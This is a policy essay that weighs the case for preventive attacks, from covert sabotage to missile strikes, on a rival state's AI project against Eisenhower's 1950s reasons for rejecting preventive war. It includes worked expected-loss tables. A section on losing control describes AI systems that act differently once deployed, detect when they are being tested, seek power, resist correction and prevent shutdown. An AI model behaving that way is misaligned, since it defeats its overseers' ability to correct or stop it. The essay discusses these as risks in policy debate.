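Most of the reasons against attacking the Soviet Union in 1954 also count against a missile strike on a rival's AI project. They count much less against a secret cyberattack, which would cost little and require neither allied bases nor a vote in Congress. Eisenhower's belief that the United States could live with a rival as strong as itself is the hardest reason to apply to AI.

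The table applies to a state that leads in AI and is considering an attack on a nuclear-armed rival, as the United States might consider attacking China.

| Reason in the 1950s | Counterpart in AI | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: surviving Soviet bombs could kill millions of Americans | Sabotage is cheap, but it could escalate to nuclear war | Holds for open attacks, weakens for covert ones |
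| Morality: a strike would kill tens of millions because of a forecast | A cyberattack might kill nobody | Weakens |
| Reach: bombers would miss some Soviet weapons | An attack would miss copies of the model weights, and skilled people | Weakens |
| Intelligence: Americans did not know where Soviet weapons were | Outsiders do not know what a rival's best model can do | Holds |
| Half measures: pressure short of war left the Soviet arsenal intact | Export controls and limited sabotage delay a rival | Weakens |
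| Allies, public and Congress: they would not support a war | Covert action does not need their support | Mostly fails for covert action |
| Aftermath: nobody knew what to do with a ruined Soviet Union | The winner would face an intact and angry rival | Holds in a different form |
| Parity: mutual deterrence made it bearable | AI parity may be less stable, and control of the AI may fail | Disputed |

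### The cost of an attack

Eisenhower expected a war with the Soviet Union to bring atomic bombs down on American cities. Stopping an AI project could bring far smaller losses. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND lists possible methods that range from cyberattacks and assassination to long-range missiles. Some would require very little investment, which makes an attack more tempting because a government may try them even if they will probably fail.

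The moral objection is also weaker. Dulles thought nobody had the right to kill tens of millions of people for a predicted benefit, but ruining a rival's training run might not kill anyone. Assassinating researchers would still be murder based on a forecast, and any attack would expose millions of people to some risk of war.

An attacker who chooses a limited method still cannot control how the other side responds. Mueller thinks an attack below some threshold would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, but that the attacker is unlikely to know exactly where that threshold lies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that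 the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Clark quotes a passage from RAND's study of preventive attack on when leaders might "roll the iron dice" by attacking first. They would have to believe both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they could use force without starting a general war. Eisenhower never believed the second of these about the Soviet Union, but a leader who thinks a cyberattack will stay secret might believe it fairly easily.

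### What an attack would miss

American planners in 1954 expected to miss some Soviet bombs, but large AI data centres are much easier to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) locates them from satellite images, permits and company announcements. In November 2026 it estimated that the computers at the largest site, which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 was second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824.

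All three are in the United States, as are most of the sites Epoch AI tracks. If the American government treated data centres as legitimate targets, it would therefore be inviting attacks on the largest collection of them.

Destroying the buildings would not set a rival back for long if the rival could get new chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a replacement could well be more powerful than the site it replaced. Smaller sites, especially those under 100 megawatts, are harder to find. The rival could also keep copies of its model weights in several places, and its researchers would remember how they built the model.

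The attacker would still have damaged something important, because a copy of the weights is of limited use without enough chips to run it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the Perry World House collection, expects countries behind the United States to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running models.

Missing a target in an attack on an AI project would also be less dangerous for the attacker than missing a Soviet bomb would have been in 1954. A surviving bomb could have destroyed an American city the same day, which added to C-now, the harm from striking. A surviving copy of a model would mostly help the rival rebuild, which adds to *r*, the chance of a later disaster after the strike, so the benefit of the attack might not last.

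### What a rival's project can do

American intelligence in 1954 knew roughly what a Soviet atomic bomb could do but not where to find it. A rival's AI project would probably be easier to find, but its capabilities would be harder to judge. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a project close to superintelligence would be hard to hide, because rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. But these signs mainly show how large a project is. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, and one site may run many different jobs at once.

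Eisenhower at least knew what his own weapons would do, whereas an AI developer may misjudge even its own model. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that the tests are imprecise, and that advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

Stealing the rival's model and running it would probably give the best information. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. But a follower could also steal the leader's model, which would let it close the gap as well as measure it.

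This reason for restraint therefore still applies. A government may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, but acting on a guess risks attacking a project that is far from succeeding, as the United States did in Iraq.

### Delay without destruction

Dulles rejected pressure on Eastern Europe and China because it would have left the Soviet arsenal, and the factories that made it, untouched. Export controls on advanced chips, by contrast, restrict something the rival needs to build AI, much as a limit on uranium would have restricted something the Soviets needed to build bombs. But neither export controls nor sabotage that ruins one training run stops the rival from building AI.

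Delay may be worth more in AI than it was in the 1950s. In the earlier invented example, a leader making five units of progress a month was 40 units ahead of a rival eight months behind. If export controls set the rival back another four months, the gap would grow to 60 units. The controls would still have to stay in place, or the leader would have to do something useful with the extra time.

Dulles's worry about allies applies more strongly to export controls than to sabotage. The United States can hack a data centre on its own, but to control the supply of advanced chips it needs the cooperation of Taiwan, where companies make a large share of them, and the Netherlands, which supplies machines essential to making them. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan. A war there could do much more damage than the controls were meant to prevent.

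Brundage suggests offering countries the newest chips on condition that they meet agreed safety standards and let others check that they do. Dulles's objection doesn't apply to this proposal, because the supplier would be trying to change how its rival builds AI rather than keep it behind forever.

### Acting in secret

Eisenhower thought he would need Congress's approval to go to war, and a public debate would have warned Moscow. Neither problem arises when a President orders covert sabotage. American law requires the President to approve covert action in writing and inform at least a few members of Congress, but it does not require a vote. Voters and allied governments also could not object to an operation they did not know about. Eisenhower used the CIA against the governments of Iran and Guatemala while insisting that he could not attack Chinese airfields on his own authority.

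So the constitutional and political obstacles that helped restrain Eisenhower mostly don't apply to a cyberattack, though they still would to a missile strike, because nobody could hide one.

Secrecy also has limits. A leader that wanted to hold a rival back for years would have to sabotage it repeatedly, and each operation might come to light. A deterrent threat also has to be known to the other side, so allies and voters could object to a policy such as MAIM before anyone carried it out.

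Some researchers want more legal restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) includes war powers among the institutional measures the United States might use to convince rivals that it would not abuse a lead in AI.

### What the winner would do

Eisenhower asked what anyone would do with a continent of ruins and starving people. A successful attack on data centres would instead leave a large country with its government, army and nuclear weapons intact, and with a strong reason to rebuild in secret. The country in the lead would have to keep watching and sabotaging it, and then do the same to the next country that came close to catching up.

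The leader might instead hope to build AI so powerful that nobody could challenge it. It would then have to persuade other countries that it would not use this power to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling" them. They argue that this would be hard because a country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, and because its leaders or their aims may change.

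This is the commitment problem with the roles reversed, because here the country in front may be unable to make a believable promise.

The winner's own citizens would also have something to fear. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon remarks that if AI really did give its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Eisenhower had a similar fear about general war, which he said would turn free countries into dictatorships.

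### Would parity be bearable?

Eisenhower could accept nuclear parity because both sides could retaliate after a surprise attack, so extra weapons made little difference. New bombers and missiles also took years to build.

Having an equally good AI model does not deter a rival the way nuclear weapons do. A country cannot use the model to guarantee the destruction of a rival that pulls ahead, and nobody has identified a level beyond which more capability stops being useful. Brundage points out that the Cold War balance became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, contacts between the two militaries and thinking about deterrence. The balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

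AI's growing role in AI research supports his worry. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If AI systems help build their successors faster, two countries that are level in March might be far apart by December. Each would then have a reason to act while they were still level.

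Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before people understand what is happening. In 1955, leaders usually had hours, and sometimes days, to find out whether a warning was real.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large lead in AI could undermine the balance that has restrained nuclear powers since the late 1950s, by letting one side cripple the other's nuclear forces in a first strike. This is an argument against a gap, so it favours parity for as long as parity lasts. It also counts against attacking to protect a lead, because the further ahead the leader gets, the more its rival has to fear for its nuclear weapons, and the more reason it has to keep them ready to launch at short notice.

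Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse at full scale, so not even a superintelligent adviser could be confident of the odds. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random or put its missile submarines in a large lake, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. If the attacker's missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country instead.

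He gives North Korea as an example of how little superiority may achieve. It has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argue, in an interview with Rodriguez, that AI can give a country only limited dominance as long as its rivals can still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

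*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state uses AI to subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. The state might ruin their economies or break into their networks without threatening an invasion. Fearon thinks that a nuclear power could still, by raising the risk of nuclear war, resist demands that touched its most vital interests. His argument is convincing about conquest, but less so about the danger the Joint Chiefs described in 1954, which was a long series of smaller losses, none of them worth a nuclear threat.

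As far as survival is concerned, Eisenhower's reason still applies, but because of nuclear weapons rather than AI. Two countries can live with AI parity if each trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear powers are also less likely to automate their forces in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they can retaliate.

### Losing control, whoever leads

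Deterrence works on leaders who fear retaliation, so it would not restrain an AI system that its own developers could not control. Rendall and colleagues consider such a loss of control the new danger in an AI race, alongside the older dangers of war and of a rival getting ahead.

Trainers reward a model for what it does, without knowing why it does it. A model with unwanted goals can therefore behave well in training and differently afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system might seek power and resist correction even if it didn't hate people. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

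The AI Security Institute wrote to the British Prime Minister in November 2026 that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

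If the institute is right, which country is ahead matters less. A model that escaped control in California could be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped in Hangzhou, and attacking the Chinese project would not protect them from the one in California. Nuclear weapons were also dangerous in accidents, but an escaped model, unlike a bomb, might act to prevent people from shutting it down.

Fearon does not answer this argument. He doubts that trying to define superintelligence is useful, because by hypothesis we cannot conceive of it, and says he has no considered view about AI systems that pursue their own aims. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be real. They accept that none of their scenarios is certain, and quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either way.

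Supporters of prevention can also cite the danger of losing control of AI. If the leader stopped its only serious rival, it could slow down and spend the extra time on safety. This may be the best argument for an attack, because it gives the leader a purpose other than domination.

But it assumes that the leader would slow down. American companies also race against each other, and Brundage notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Removing the Chinese projects would leave that pressure in place. China might also move its work to hidden sites, hurry to catch up and take less care.

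### A worked case

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice between waiting and attacking depends on the risk of escalation. Suppose that if the leader waits, its rival has a 20 per cent chance of catching up and starting a war that causes losses of 100 units. Covert sabotage would directly cause losses of 1 unit and cut the chance of that war to 15 per cent. A missile strike would directly cause losses of 5 units and cut the chance to 10 per cent. Either attack might lead to a nuclear war, which would also cause losses of 100 units.

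If *e* is the chance of such a war, C-now for sabotage is 1 + 100*e*. The benefit of sabotage is (20 − 15) per cent of 100, or 5 units, so it is worthwhile only if *e* is below 4 per cent.

| Choice | Direct losses | Expected losses from escalation | Expected losses from a later war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Covert sabotage, *e* = 2 per cent | 1 | 2 | 15 | 18 |
| Covert sabotage, *e* = 5 per cent | 1 | 5 | 15 | 21 |
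| Missile strike, *e* = 20 per cent | 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| Missile strike that removes the later danger, *e* = 20 per cent | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 |

The result depends mainly on the chance of escalation, *e*. The missile strike is worse than waiting even if it works perfectly. Sabotage is better than waiting if *e* is 2 per cent and worse if it is 5, and no adviser could honestly tell a president which figure is right. The direct cost matters much less, since doubling it would only lower the break-even value of *e* from 4 per cent to 3. A longer-lasting effect would matter more. If sabotage cut the chance of a later war to 10 per cent, it would be better than waiting at any *e* below 9 per cent.

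The danger of losing control of AI needs another term. Let L be the harm from losing control, *m* the chance of it if the race continues, and *n* the chance of it after an attack. The attack is worthwhile if

**C-now < (*p* − *r*) × C-later + (*m* − *n*) × L.**

Suppose L is 100 units and *m* is 10 per cent. If sabotage gives the leader time to work on safety and *n* falls to 5 per cent, the limit on *e* rises from 4 per cent to 9 per cent. If sabotage drives the rival to hide its work and skip safety work, *n* might rise to 15 per cent. The attack would then have no benefit and would be a mistake even with no risk of escalation. Anyone who defends an attack on grounds of safety therefore has to show that it would make both countries' projects safer overall, not only that it would slow one of them.

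### Deterrence, resilience and agreement

Instead of waging preventive war, Eisenhower chose to deter an attack, protect the forces that would retaliate and look for agreements, and each of these policies has a counterpart in AI.

A country can deter attacks on its AI industry by threatening to punish the attacker. Mueller thinks this may cost less than defending every data centre, chip factory and researcher, but the threat has to be believable, and a threat of nuclear retaliation for a minor cyberattack would not be. He notes that putting likely targets near civilians can make a threat more believable, because an attack then looks more likely to escalate. Under MAIM, governments would instead build data centres far from cities. This would save lives if deterrence failed, but it would also make a strike easier to contemplate.

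Resilience means making an attack less useful. Mueller's suggestions include spare capacity, sites in allied countries and no single facility that everything else depends on. The owner has to pay for this in advance, and an attacker can still look for the weakest point. But these measures let a government wait for better evidence, as did the bomber alert that SAC began in 1957. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a national AI strategy.

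Reassurance can also lower the danger, even if nobody fully believes it. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that AI can bring lasting dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. In the earlier example, a follower that put the chance of domination at about 73 per cent found it worthwhile to strike and lose 40 units. If American promises and laws halved its estimate of the chance that the United States would use its power, the chance of domination would fall to about 36 per cent and a strike would no longer be worthwhile.

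On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

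A week later the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers report risks and incidents.
- Independent experts check their work.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

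None of these would limit how powerful a country's AI could become. The compact could reduce the danger of losing control without preventing a rival from catching up. That may make it easier to negotiate, because the United States would not have to give up its lead and China would not have to accept second place. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) used a mathematical model of the race and found that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. But Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

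Inspection would be difficult for the same reason Open Skies was. Inspectors who could confirm that a data centre was following the rules would also learn where it was vulnerable and how advanced its models were. Brundage therefore wants methods of checking that protect each country's secrets, and rewards for taking part, such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI. The superpowers agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals only when neither was clearly ahead. A country that is behind in AI has little reason to accept limits on capability that would keep it behind, so the leader would probably have to offer something in return, such as advanced chips.
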